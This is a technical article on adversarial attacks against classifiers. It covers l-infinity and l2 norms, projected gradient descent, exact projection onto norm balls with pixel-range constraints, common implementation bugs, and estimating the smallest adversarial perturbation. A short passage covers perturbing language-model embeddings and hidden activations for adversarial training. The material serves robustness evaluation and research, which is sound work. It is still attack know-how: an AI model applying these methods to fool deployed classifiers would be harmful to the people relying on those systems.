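# Projections onto l-infinity and l2 balls in adversarial attacks, and estimating the smallest adversarial perturbation by binary search on the radius

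## Adversarial perturbations and the two questions an attack can answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning classifier's input that changes the label it assigns. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice while the new label is plainly wrong. Researchers compute these perturbations partly to attack models and partly to measure how stable their decisions are. A classifier's decision is more stable around an image if it takes a larger change to flip the label. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a perturbation no larger than a preset limit. Running PGD repeatedly with different limits gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation that works.

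*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) coined the term *adversarial example* for an input altered in this way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that on some datasets, including ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

A classifier takes an input $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes one score per class. In a neural network these scores are usually the *logits* $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, which the final softmax function turns into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. If a picture $x$ produces logits of 2.1 for "cat", 1.8 for "fox" and −0.5 for "truck", the label is "cat". A perturbation $\delta$ that raises the fox logit above the cat logit makes $x + \delta$ an adversarial example.

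PGD-style attacks assume *white-box access*, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters and can therefore compute the gradient of any logit with respect to the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defends this assumption as conservative and realistic, since an attacker who can only send inputs to a model can often train a substitute and transfer attacks from it. The paper also distinguishes *targeted* examples, which must receive one particular wrong label, from *untargeted* ones, which may receive any wrong label. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted perturbations across all wrong labels, and it is the relevant one for judging how stable a decision is.

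### Norms and the pixel box

"Small" needs a definition, and two norms cover most of the literature. The *l-infinity norm* of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The *l2 norm* is its Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

For $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0.12)$, the l-infinity norm is 0.12 and the l2 norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144} = 0.13$. Raising the first two coordinates to 0.12 does not change the l-infinity norm, but it increases the l2 norm to about 0.21.

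The gap between the two norms widens with the number of coordinates, because a perturbation that moves all $n$ of them by $\varepsilon$ has l-infinity norm $\varepsilon$ and l2 norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 coordinates. Moving every coordinate by 1/255, one step of an 8-bit image, gives an l-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 2.03, so a radius under one norm means little under the other. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images with changes of about this size, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

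L-infinity and l2 perturbations also look different. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes l-infinity perturbations as small changes that affect all features, and l2 perturbations as spread out but still localised. Neither norm accurately measures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

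An attacked image must also have valid pixel values. These are usually scaled to $[0, 1]$, so every coordinate has to satisfy $0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$, a constraint called the *pixel box*. How far the box lets a coordinate move depends on its starting value. A coordinate at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, whatever the radius, though it can fall much further. An 8-bit file adds a further constraint because it stores only whole-number intensities from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem and then rounded the result. Their perturbations were small enough that rounding degraded the attack somewhat, so where necessary they restored its quality by changing one pixel value at a time.

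### The fixed-budget problem and the minimum-norm problem

Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$, and suppose that the classifier gets $x$ right. A *fixed-budget attack* starts from a radius $\varepsilon$ and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. A *minimum-norm attack* has no radius to start from and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label:

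$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta), \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

An attack can answer whether any perturbation of a given size changes the label, or how small a perturbation can be and still change it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two questions in essentially this form. The first is the fixed-budget problem, whose radius *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes as "an arbitrarily chosen constant".

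For deep networks, the minimum-norm problem came first. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in the l2 norm, with a pixel box constraint and a chosen target label. Because they regarded an exact solution as hard to compute, they instead minimised $c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$ plus a loss that falls as the network's prediction moves towards the target label, and searched for the weight $c$ that gave the smallest successful perturbation. Outside deep learning, Battista Biggio and colleagues had already presented a bounded-distance attack earlier in 2013. In the version they later posted online, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the attacker minimises the classifier's score for a malicious sample subject to a limit on how far the sample moves.

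The minimum-norm problem is hard because of its constraint. The norm is convex and easy to minimise, but the set of misclassified inputs is generally not convex, since a point halfway between two misclassified inputs may have the correct label. This happens even when every logit is a linear function of the input. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that in this case the inputs that share the label of $x$ fill a convex polyhedron, and the misclassified inputs are everything outside it. One can still find the nearest misclassified point by measuring the distance to the boundary with each rival class and taking the smallest. A neural network has curved, irregular boundaries, and there is no such short list of distances to check. Hein and Andriushchenko call the general problem "non-convex and thus intractable".

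Nor can an attack simply follow the gradient of the predicted label. A classifier divides the input space into regions, each with a constant label, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes it. Inside a region a tiny step leaves the label as it was, so the derivative is zero in every direction, and at the border the label jumps and has no derivative at all. The logits do change under a tiny step. Attacks therefore work with a function of the logits, such as the *margin*

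$$m(x') = \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x'),$$

which is negative while the label is correct and positive once it is wrong. In the cat picture it is 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such substitutes for the label constraint, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst.

The fixed-budget problem is also hard. Liang and colleagues point out that its objective is non-concave for typical losses and networks, so an attack that increases the loss step by step can stop at a local maximum. The constraints are much easier to handle, because the ball $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ and the pixel box are both convex. An attack that steps outside them can return by projection, which moves it to the nearest allowed point.

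### The robustness radius

The *robustness radius* $r^*$ is the smallest perturbation norm that changes the label of a given input, under a given norm and pixel box. It is the optimal value of the minimum-norm problem, and it also determines whether the fixed-budget problem has a misclassification to find at each radius $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $r^*$, a misclassification exists within $\varepsilon$, because the ball contains a perturbation of norm $r^*$ that changes the label. If $\varepsilon$ is below $r^*$, none exists. When $\varepsilon$ equals $r^*$, the answer depends on whether a tie between two logits counts as a misclassification, as it does under the constraint above. In practice an attack has to step slightly past the tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened their final perturbations by 2%.

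The same link follows from the margin. Let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the largest margin over all perturbations within $\varepsilon$ and the pixel box. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so $M$ never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and $r^*$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which $M(\varepsilon)$ is zero or more.

This version is exact only when the loss is the margin. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With three or more classes, the point that maximizes cross-entropy within the radius can be correctly classified even when another point within the radius is misclassified. Suppose one perturbation gives probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, and another gives 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one other class. The first has the higher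 cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second changes the predicted label.

A more serious limitation is that the equivalence between the two problems concerns exact solutions, which a gradient attack on a neural network may not find. If an attack succeeds, anyone can check its perturbation, and $r^*$ is at most that perturbation's norm. If an attack fails at radius $\varepsilon$, either no adversarial perturbation exists within that radius or the attack missed it. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat attacks as a way to construct upper bounds on robustness and leave lower bounds to proofs, which they consider sound but substantially harder to carry out.

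Estimating $r^*$ for each input in a test set gives more information than measuring the success rate at one radius. The share of inputs whose $r^*$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ is the model's accuracy under a perfect attack at that radius, and plotting this accuracy against $\varepsilon$ gives a robustness-perturbation curve.

### The linear classifier

With a linear classifier the minimum-norm problem has a closed answer. Let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, with one label where $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. A perturbation changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, so reaching the boundary $f = 0$ requires $w^\top\delta = -f(x)$. The largest change in score that a perturbation of norm 1 can bring about is the *dual norm* of the weights, which Faghri and colleagues define as

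$$\|w\|_* = \sup\{\, |w^\top \delta| : \|\delta\| \le 1 \,\}.$$

A perturbation of norm $\|\delta\|$ can therefore change the score by at most $\|w\|_*\,\|\delta\|$ (for these norms, Hölder's inequality). To cancel a score of $f(x)$ it needs a norm of at least $|f(x)| / \|w\|_*$, and a perturbation in the best direction needs no more. As long as the pixel box does not get in the way,

$$r^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

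The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values. If every $|\delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the sum $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$, which gives $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the perturbation of a given l2 norm that maximizes the sum points in the direction of $w$.

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.2$ equals $1.5 - 2 + 1.2 = 0.7$ at $x = (0.5, 0.5)$. Its weights $(3, -4)$ have l1 norm 7 and l2 norm 5, so the l-infinity distance from $x$ to the boundary is 0.7/7 = 0.1 and the l2 distance is 0.7/5 = 0.14.

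| Norm to minimise | Best $\delta$ | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | $x + \delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | (0.4, 0.6) |
| l2 | (−0.084, 0.112) | 0.112 | 0.14 | (0.416, 0.612) |

Both attacked inputs are within the allowed pixel range and score exactly 0. Each perturbation is the smallest possible under its own norm but slightly larger than the minimum under the other.

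The directions differ because the norms measure the size of a perturbation differently. Under the l-infinity norm, only the largest change counts. Once $x_2$ has moved by 0.1, moving $x_1$ by 0.1 as well leaves the norm unchanged and lowers the score by another 0.3, so the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full amount, however small its weight. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a little extra movement in a coordinate adds more to that sum the further the coordinate has already moved. The best perturbation therefore moves the coordinates in proportion to their weights, here by 0.084 and 0.112, a ratio of 3 to 4. In a drawing, the l-infinity ball around $x$ is a square that grows until one corner touches the boundary line, and the l2 ball is a disc that grows until it touches the line where the radius meets it at a right angle.

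Of the four ways to change both coordinates by 0.1, only $(-0.1, 0.1)$ takes the score to 0, so only that corner of the square touches the boundary. Two others change the score by only 0.1, and the last raises it to 1.4. With thousands of coordinates, random noise of the same size would seldom have the right combination of signs. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mainly by how the effect of the sign perturbation grows with the number of coordinates. If there are $n$ coordinates and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, while its l-infinity norm stays at $\varepsilon$. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of them after the sign perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

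Where the pixel box restricts the perturbation, the formula gives only a lower bound on the robustness radius. At $x = (0.02, 0.1)$ the same classifier gives a score of 0.86, and the formula gives an l-infinity distance of 0.86/7, about 0.123. But $x_1$ can fall by only 0.02 before it reaches 0, which lowers the score by 0.06, so $x_2$ must rise by 0.2 to lower it by the remaining 0.80. The robustness radius is therefore 0.2.

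With more than two classes, the calculation runs once per rival class, using the gap between the two scores and the difference between the two weight vectors. Hein and Andriushchenko give the smallest result as the exact distance when the input is not constrained to a box. For a neural network, the gradient of the loss or margin replaces $w$, but it matches the network's behaviour only near the point where the attacker computes it. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which is the exact worst case for logistic regression and an approximation for a deep network. Smaller steps with a fresh gradient each time follow a curved boundary better, but they can add up to more than $\varepsilon$, so the attack needs a way to bring the perturbation back into the ball.

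## Projecting onto an l-infinity ball and onto an l2 ball

When a gradient step carries a perturbation out of the ball, projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside. Let $v$ be the perturbation after the step and $C$ the set of allowed perturbations. The *Euclidean projection* of $v$ onto $C$, in the definition that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, use for their attacks, is

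$$P_C(v) = \arg\min_{\delta \in C} \|\delta - v\|_2^2.$$

If $v$ is already in $C$, it is its own nearest point and stays where it is.

The distance in this definition is the l2 distance even when $C$ is an l-infinity ball. The ball's norm only defines which perturbations are allowed. Measuring the distance to $v$ in the l-infinity norm would produce ties. For example, with a radius of 0.03 and $v = (0.05, 0.01)$, every point $(0.03, t)$ with $t$ between −0.01 and 0.03 is 0.02 away from $v$ in the l-infinity norm, but only $(0.03, 0.01)$ is nearest in l2.

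### Why there is exactly one nearest point

A nearest point exists whenever $C$ is non-empty and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. If some allowed perturbation is at distance $d$ from $v$, then the nearest point must be among the allowed perturbations within $d$ of $v$. These form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous function such as distance always reaches its minimum. If the ball excluded its boundary, by requiring a norm strictly below $\varepsilon$, a point outside it would have no nearest allowed point, because another allowed point would always be slightly closer.

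The nearest point is unique because $C$ is convex. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are both points of $C$ nearest to $v$, at distance $d$. Their midpoint is also in $C$, and its squared distance from $v$ is $d^2 - \|p - q\|_2^2/4$. No point of $C$ is closer to $v$ than distance $d$, so $p = q$. A nonconvex set can have more than one nearest point, as with a circle, whose points are all equally near to its centre.

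Projection onto a closed convex set also never increases the l2 distance between two points. Let $p$ be the projection of $v$, and $q$ any point of $C$. A small move from $p$ towards $q$ stays inside $C$, and it would bring $p$ closer to $v$ if the directions $v - p$ and $q - p$ made an angle of less than 90 degrees. Since $p$ is already the nearest point, they do not, which means that

$$(v - p)^\top (q - p) \le 0.$$

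Now let $q$ be the projection of a second point $u$. The same reasoning gives $(u - q)^\top (p - q) \le 0$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields

$$\|p - q\|_2^2 \;\le\; (v - u)^\top (p - q) \;\le\; \|v - u\|_2\,\|p - q\|_2,$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by $\|p - q\|_2$ leaves $\|p - q\|_2 \le \|v - u\|_2$. (If $p = q$ there is nothing to prove.)

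This matters to an attack when $C$ contains an adversarial perturbation $\delta^*$. Because $\delta^*$ is its own projection, projecting $v$ cannot move it further from $\delta^*$. The projection can still lower the loss, undoing part of the increase from the gradient step.

### Clipping and rescaling

In the l-infinity ball each coordinate can take any value in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, whatever the others do. The squared distance is also a sum with one term per coordinate, so the projection solves

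$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i (\delta_i - v_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\varepsilon \le \delta_i \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i.$$

No term and no constraint involves two coordinates at once, and minimising each term separately therefore minimises the sum. The number in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ nearest to $v_i$ is $v_i$ itself if it lies in the interval, and otherwise the closer end. The projection *clips* each coordinate:

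$$P_\infty(v)_i = \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, v_i)).$$

The l2 constraint ties the coordinates together, so they can no longer be treated one at a time. Here the triangle inequality gives the answer. Suppose that $\|v\|_2 > \varepsilon$. Any $\delta$ in the ball satisfies

$$\|v - \delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \|v\|_2 - \|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \|v\|_2 - \varepsilon.$$

The perturbation $\varepsilon v / \|v\|_2$ has norm $\varepsilon$ and lies exactly $\|v\|_2 - \varepsilon$ from $v$, so nothing in the ball is nearer. The projection leaves $v$ alone if its norm is at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise multiplies it by $\varepsilon$ divided by its norm:

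$$P_2(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \|v\|_2 \le \varepsilon, \\ \varepsilon\, v / \|v\|_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues instead use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to penalise squared length, a method that can also handle the pixel box. Without the box, they minimise $\sum_i (\delta_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda(\sum_i \delta_i^2 - \varepsilon^2)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta_i = v_i/(1 + \lambda)$, so every coordinate shrinks by the same factor. The norm equals $\varepsilon$ when $\lambda = \|v\|_2/\varepsilon - 1$, which gives the same rescaling as before.

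To show how the two projections differ, we project the vector from the earlier norm example, $v = (0.03, -0.04, 0.12)$, onto an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05 and an l2 ball of radius 0.065.

| | Perturbation | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | l2 distance from $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | (0.03, −0.04, 0.12) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Clipped at 0.05 | (0.03, −0.04, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.07 |
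| Rescaled to 0.065 | (0.015, −0.02, 0.06) | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Rescaling halves all three coordinates, so the vector keeps its direction, while clipping shrinks only the third and turns the vector by about 22 degrees. In general, clipping changes the direction unless every coordinate is already within the limit or all the non-zero coordinates have the same magnitude.

Scaling $v$ down until its largest coordinate is 0.05 also brings it into the l-infinity ball and keeps its direction. The result, about $(0.013, -0.017, 0.05)$, is an allowed perturbation but not the projection, because it is 0.076 from $v$, while the projection is 0.07 away. Scaling shrinks the first two coordinates even though they were already within the l-infinity limit.

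The two formulas also reproduce the best perturbations for the earlier linear classifier, $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its score falls fastest in the direction $(-3, 4)$, and a step of that full vector lands far outside any ball of interest. Clipping the step at 0.1 gives $(-0.1, 0.1)$, and rescaling it to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.14 gives $(-0.084, 0.112)$.

A shorter step would still work for l2 if it left the ball, because rescaling keeps its direction. It might not work for l-infinity. For example, clipping $(-0.09, 0.12)$ at 0.1 gives $(-0.09, 0.1)$, which misses the corner of the square and leaves the score at 0.03. A step along the sign of the gradient, the usual choice in l-infinity attacks, moves both coordinates by the same amount and reaches the corner.

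### The l-infinity ball with the pixel box

Adding the pixel box to the l-infinity ball requires only a change of limits. The condition $0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$ confines $\delta_i$ to the interval from $-x_i$ to $1 - x_i$, and the radius confines it to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Both conditions hold where the intervals overlap, so the exact projection clips each $v_i$ to

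$$\big[\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i),\; \min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i)\big].$$

Code can also clip $v_i$ to one interval and then to the other. Liang and colleagues prove that either order gives the exact projection, using a general theorem about successive projections in one dimension. This can be checked without the theorem for these two intervals, which both contain 0 because the unperturbed pixel is valid. If $v_i$ is positive, only the upper limits can take effect, and both orders return the smallest of $v_i$, $\varepsilon$ and $1 - x_i$. If $v_i$ is negative, both return the largest of $v_i$, $-\varepsilon$ and $-x_i$.

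If a pixel is at 0.98, the radius is 0.05 and the proposed change is 0.12, clipping to the l-infinity ball first reduces the change to 0.05, and clipping to the box then reduces it to 0.02. Clipping to the box first also gives 0.02, which is already within the ball. A proposed change of −0.12 becomes −0.05 in either order. With an l2 ball, the order generally matters, and neither order is guaranteed to give the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box.

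Many implementations store the attacked input $x + \delta$ instead of $\delta$ and clip each coordinate to $[x_i - \varepsilon, x_i + \varepsilon]$ and to $[0, 1]$, which gives the same result. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses this combined projection against vision-language models, which take images and text as input, with radii from 1/255 to 16/255. Each step changes a pixel by 0.5/255 and the attack takes up to 500 steps, so without projection a pixel could drift by 250/255, almost the full range.

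### Two errors in code

Radii such as 8/255 assume pixel values between 0 and 1, but many classifiers first normalise each pixel by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$, often with a separate pair for each colour channel. The mean cancels in the difference between two images, so a pixel change of $\delta_i$ becomes a normalised change of $\delta_i/\sigma$. An attack that applies a pixel radius to normalised inputs therefore uses the wrong units.

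Suppose that inputs are normalised with mean $\mu = 0.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$. Clipping the normalised perturbation at 8/255 limits the pixel change to 2/255, a quarter of the intended radius, so a model that survives the attack looks more robust than it is. A search for the smallest perturbation in normalised units also overstates robustness, because it can return 8/255 when the robustness radius is 2/255 in pixel units.

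The same confusion over the pixel box can instead make the attack look stronger than it is. Valid normalised values in this example run from −2 to 2, so code that clips them to $[0, 1]$ forces every pixel into the range from 0.5 to 0.75. This can change an image by far more than $\varepsilon$.

Converting the limits is straightforward for l-infinity, where each channel gets the radius $\varepsilon/\sigma$. For l2, if the channels have different standard deviations, the ball becomes an ellipsoid in normalised units, and plain rescaling no longer gives the projection. It is simpler to keep the attack in pixel units. Kim (2020) tells users of *Torchattacks*, a PyTorch library of attacks, to scale inputs to $[0, 1]$ and add the normalisation to the model as a layer, so that the gradient is taken with respect to pixel values.

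The second error concerns batches. Attack code usually processes many inputs at once in a single array, and a careless call to a norm function returns the l2 norm of the entire array. For $B$ perturbations $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(B)}$, that number is

$$\sqrt{\|v^{(1)}\|_2^2 + \dots + \|v^{(B)}\|_2^2}.$$

If each of the $B$ perturbations in a batch has norm $\varepsilon$, none needs projecting, but the array holding the whole batch has norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{B}$, so the code shrinks each perturbation to norm $\varepsilon/\sqrt{B}$. In a batch of 100, that is a tenth of the allowed radius. When the perturbations have different norms, some can end up further below the radius than others. With a radius of 0.5 and two perturbations of norm 1.2 and 0.5, the correct projection gives both a norm of 0.5, while the batch-wide version multiplies both by 0.5/1.3, leaving norms of about 0.46 and 0.19.

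Checking the norms of the perturbations doesn't reveal this error, because they are all within the radius. A better test is to run the attack again with one input per batch and the same starting points. If the perturbations change noticeably, some calculation is probably mixing inputs. The correct code computes one norm per input, over all of that input's coordinates. Clipping at a fixed radius avoids the error because it never combines coordinates.

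### Embeddings and hidden activations

The l2 rescaling is also common in attacks on language models, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding and pass these vectors through many layers. Researchers use such attacks largely for adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, require perturbed images to stay within a radius and the range $[0, 1]$, but perturbed embeddings only within a radius. Because embeddings have no pixel range to respect, rescaling alone gives the exact projection. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set a separate l2 limit for each token, so each token's perturbation can be projected independently, much as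 clipping treats each coordinate independently. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, applied this per-token projection after each of ten steps in an attack on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Embeddings have no natural scale like that of pixels, so Elimadi set the radius to between 5% and 10% of their average norm. Other attacks perturb the hidden activations, the vectors that pass between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that perturbing several layers, each with its own l2 limit, typically worked better than perturbing one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also perturbs several layers, using four layers and a fixed radius of 2.0 for three different models.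 The same radius allows a larger relative change in a model whose activation vectors are typically shorter.

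## Projecting onto an l2 ball when pixel values must stay in range

An l2 limit applies to the combined size of all the coordinates, rather than to each one separately as an l-infinity limit does. If clipping a pixel to its range reduces its change, the other coordinates can therefore change more. Code that rescales the perturbation onto the ball and then clips it to the box doesn't make this adjustment. The result is always an allowed perturbation, but it can be further from $v$ than necessary and much shorter than the radius permits.

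### Rescaling and clipping in turn

Suppose the input is $x = (0.9, 0.5)$, the radius is 0.3 and a gradient step has produced $v = (0.6, 0.3)$. Within the box, the first pixel can rise by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5.

| Method | Perturbation | l2 norm | l2 distance from $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.1, 0.134) | 0.167 | 0.527 |
| Box, then ball | (0.095, 0.285) | 0.3 | 0.505 |
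| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.283) | 0.3 | 0.500 |

Rescaling first turns $v$ into $(0.268, 0.134)$, and clipping then cuts the first coordinate to 0.1. The result uses little more than half the radius because the second coordinate was scaled down when the first was still 0.268. Clipping first gives $(0.1, 0.3)$, whose norm of 0.316 is slightly too large. Rescaling then shrinks both coordinates by about 5%, although the first could have stayed at 0.1. The exact projection keeps the first coordinate at 0.1 and shrinks only the second.

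Liang and colleagues prove that rescaling and clipping, in either order, leave the perturbation inside both the $\ell_2$ ball and the box. Both cases rely on the box containing $\delta = 0$, which it does because the unperturbed image is valid. If rescaling comes first, it brings the norm to at most $\varepsilon$. Clipping then cannot increase the norm, because it never increases the distance between two points and leaves the zero vector unchanged. If clipping comes first, it puts every coordinate within its limits. Rescaling then keeps the coordinates within those limits because it multiplies them all by one factor between 0 and 1, which moves each towards 0 without changing its sign.

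Repeating the two projections does not improve the result, because projecting a point that is already in both sets leaves it unchanged. But applying both projections, like applying one, cannot move $v$ further from any allowed adversarial perturbation.

Clipping first is exact in three common cases: when the clipped vector already fits in the ball, when $v$ was already inside the box, and when every clipped pixel started at the limit it was clipped to, such as a black background pixel that the step pushes below 0. In the last case, clipping sets the pixel's perturbation to 0, and rescaling keeps it at 0.

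Rescaling before clipping can leave the perturbation well inside the ball when many pixels are already at a limit of their range. Suppose that the perturbation $v$ lies outside the ball and half of its squared length comes from darkening pixels that are already black. After $v$ is rescaled to norm $\varepsilon$, clipping removes that half, so the final norm is about $0.71\varepsilon$, or less if other pixels are clipped too.

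This may be partly why Liang and colleagues found clipping first to be "a much better approximation" in their experiments, but clipping first is not always better. With $x = (0.75, 0.5)$, $v = (0.9, 0.2)$ and a radius of 0.3, rescaling first gives a point 0.664 from $v$ and clipping first gives one 0.666 away, while the exact projection is 0.651 away.

### Deriving the exact projection

The exact answer comes from the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that the previous section used for the ball alone. This time the minimisation runs only over perturbations inside the box:

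$$\min_{-x_i \le \delta_i \le 1 - x_i} \;\sum_i (\delta_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \delta_i^2 - \varepsilon^2\Big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, each coordinate has its own term, a parabola whose lowest point is at $v_i/(1+\lambda)$. On an interval, a parabola is lowest at the point nearest to that value, so

$$\delta_i(\lambda) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{v_i}{1+\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ moves a number to the nearest point of $[-x_i, 1-x_i]$. If $\mathrm{clip}(v)$ already has norm at most $\varepsilon$, then $\lambda = 0$ and clipping is the whole projection. Otherwise $\lambda$ is the positive number for which $\delta(\lambda)$ has norm exactly $\varepsilon$.

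To see that this really is the nearest point, let $\delta$ be any perturbation inside both the ball and the box. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\|\delta - v\|_2^2 &\ge \|\delta - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\big(\|\delta\|_2^2 - \varepsilon^2\big) \\
&\ge \|\delta(\lambda) - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\big(\|\delta(\lambda)\|_2^2 - \varepsilon^2\big) \\
&= \|\delta(\lambda) - v\|_2^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step adds a term that is zero or negative, because $\delta$ is in the ball. The second step holds because $\delta(\lambda)$ minimises the resulting expression over the box. The added term is zero in the last step, because either $\lambda = 0$ or the norm of $\delta(\lambda)$ equals $\varepsilon$.

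We can find $\lambda$ by bisection, because the norm of $\delta(\lambda)$ falls continuously as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda = 0$ the norm is above $\varepsilon$, since otherwise no search would be necessary. At $\lambda = \|v\|_2/\varepsilon - 1$ it is at most $\varepsilon$, because the vector inside the clip is $v$ rescaled to norm $\varepsilon$ and clipping cannot lengthen it. The right value therefore lies between these two. Each step computes the norm at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval that contains the right value. In the example, the interval runs from 0 to 1.236 and the right value is about 0.0607. Twenty halvings narrow the interval to a width of about one millionth.

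Wang and colleagues give the same formula, derivation and starting interval. They call the solution closed-form, although one number in it must be found by search. They distinguish their problem from the one Hein and Andriushchenko solved earlier, which minimises the norm subject to the box constraint and a linear approximation of the classifier. Wang and colleagues treat the norm as a hard limit, so the attack can use any loss to choose its steps.

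The formula also shows that rescaling and then clipping amounts to using the upper end of the interval, $\lambda = \|v\|_2/\varepsilon - 1$, without searching for a smaller $\lambda$. So no coordinate of the result can be larger in magnitude than in the exact projection, and some are often smaller.

Each input in a batch needs its own $\lambda$. Returning the perturbation at the upper end of the final bisection interval is sensible because its norm is at most $\varepsilon$, apart from floating-point error.

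### Finding the scale by sorting

*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) replaces bisection with a direct calculation for the closely related problem of scaling a direction, such as random noise, so that its norm after clipping is exactly $\varepsilon$. The usual factor $\varepsilon/\|v\|_2$ is too small because clipping shortens the scaled vector, and increasing the factor causes more pixels to be clipped.

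Write $\eta$ for the scale and $c_i$ for the room that pixel $i$ has in the direction of $v_i$, which is $1 - x_i$ if $v_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Then

$$\|\mathrm{clip}(\eta v)\|_2^2 = \sum_i \min\big(\eta^2 v_i^2,\; c_i^2\big).$$

As a function of $\eta^2$, each term rises in a straight line until the pixel reaches its limit at $\eta^2 = c_i^2/v_i^2$, and is constant from there on. The sum is piecewise linear, with one breakpoint per coordinate, so finding the scale means finding the segment on which the sum reaches $\varepsilon^2$:

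1. Compute the breakpoint $c_i^2/v_i^2$ for every coordinate with $v_i \neq 0$, and sort them in increasing order.
2. Work out the slope of each segment. It starts at $\|v\|_2^2$ and drops by $v_i^2$ at the breakpoint of coordinate $i$.
3. Multiply each segment's slope by its width and add up the products, which gives the squared norm at every breakpoint.
4. Take the first breakpoint $b$ at which the squared norm $N$ is at least $\varepsilon^2$. If $m$ is the slope of the segment that ends there, then $\eta^2 = b - (N - \varepsilon^2)/m$.

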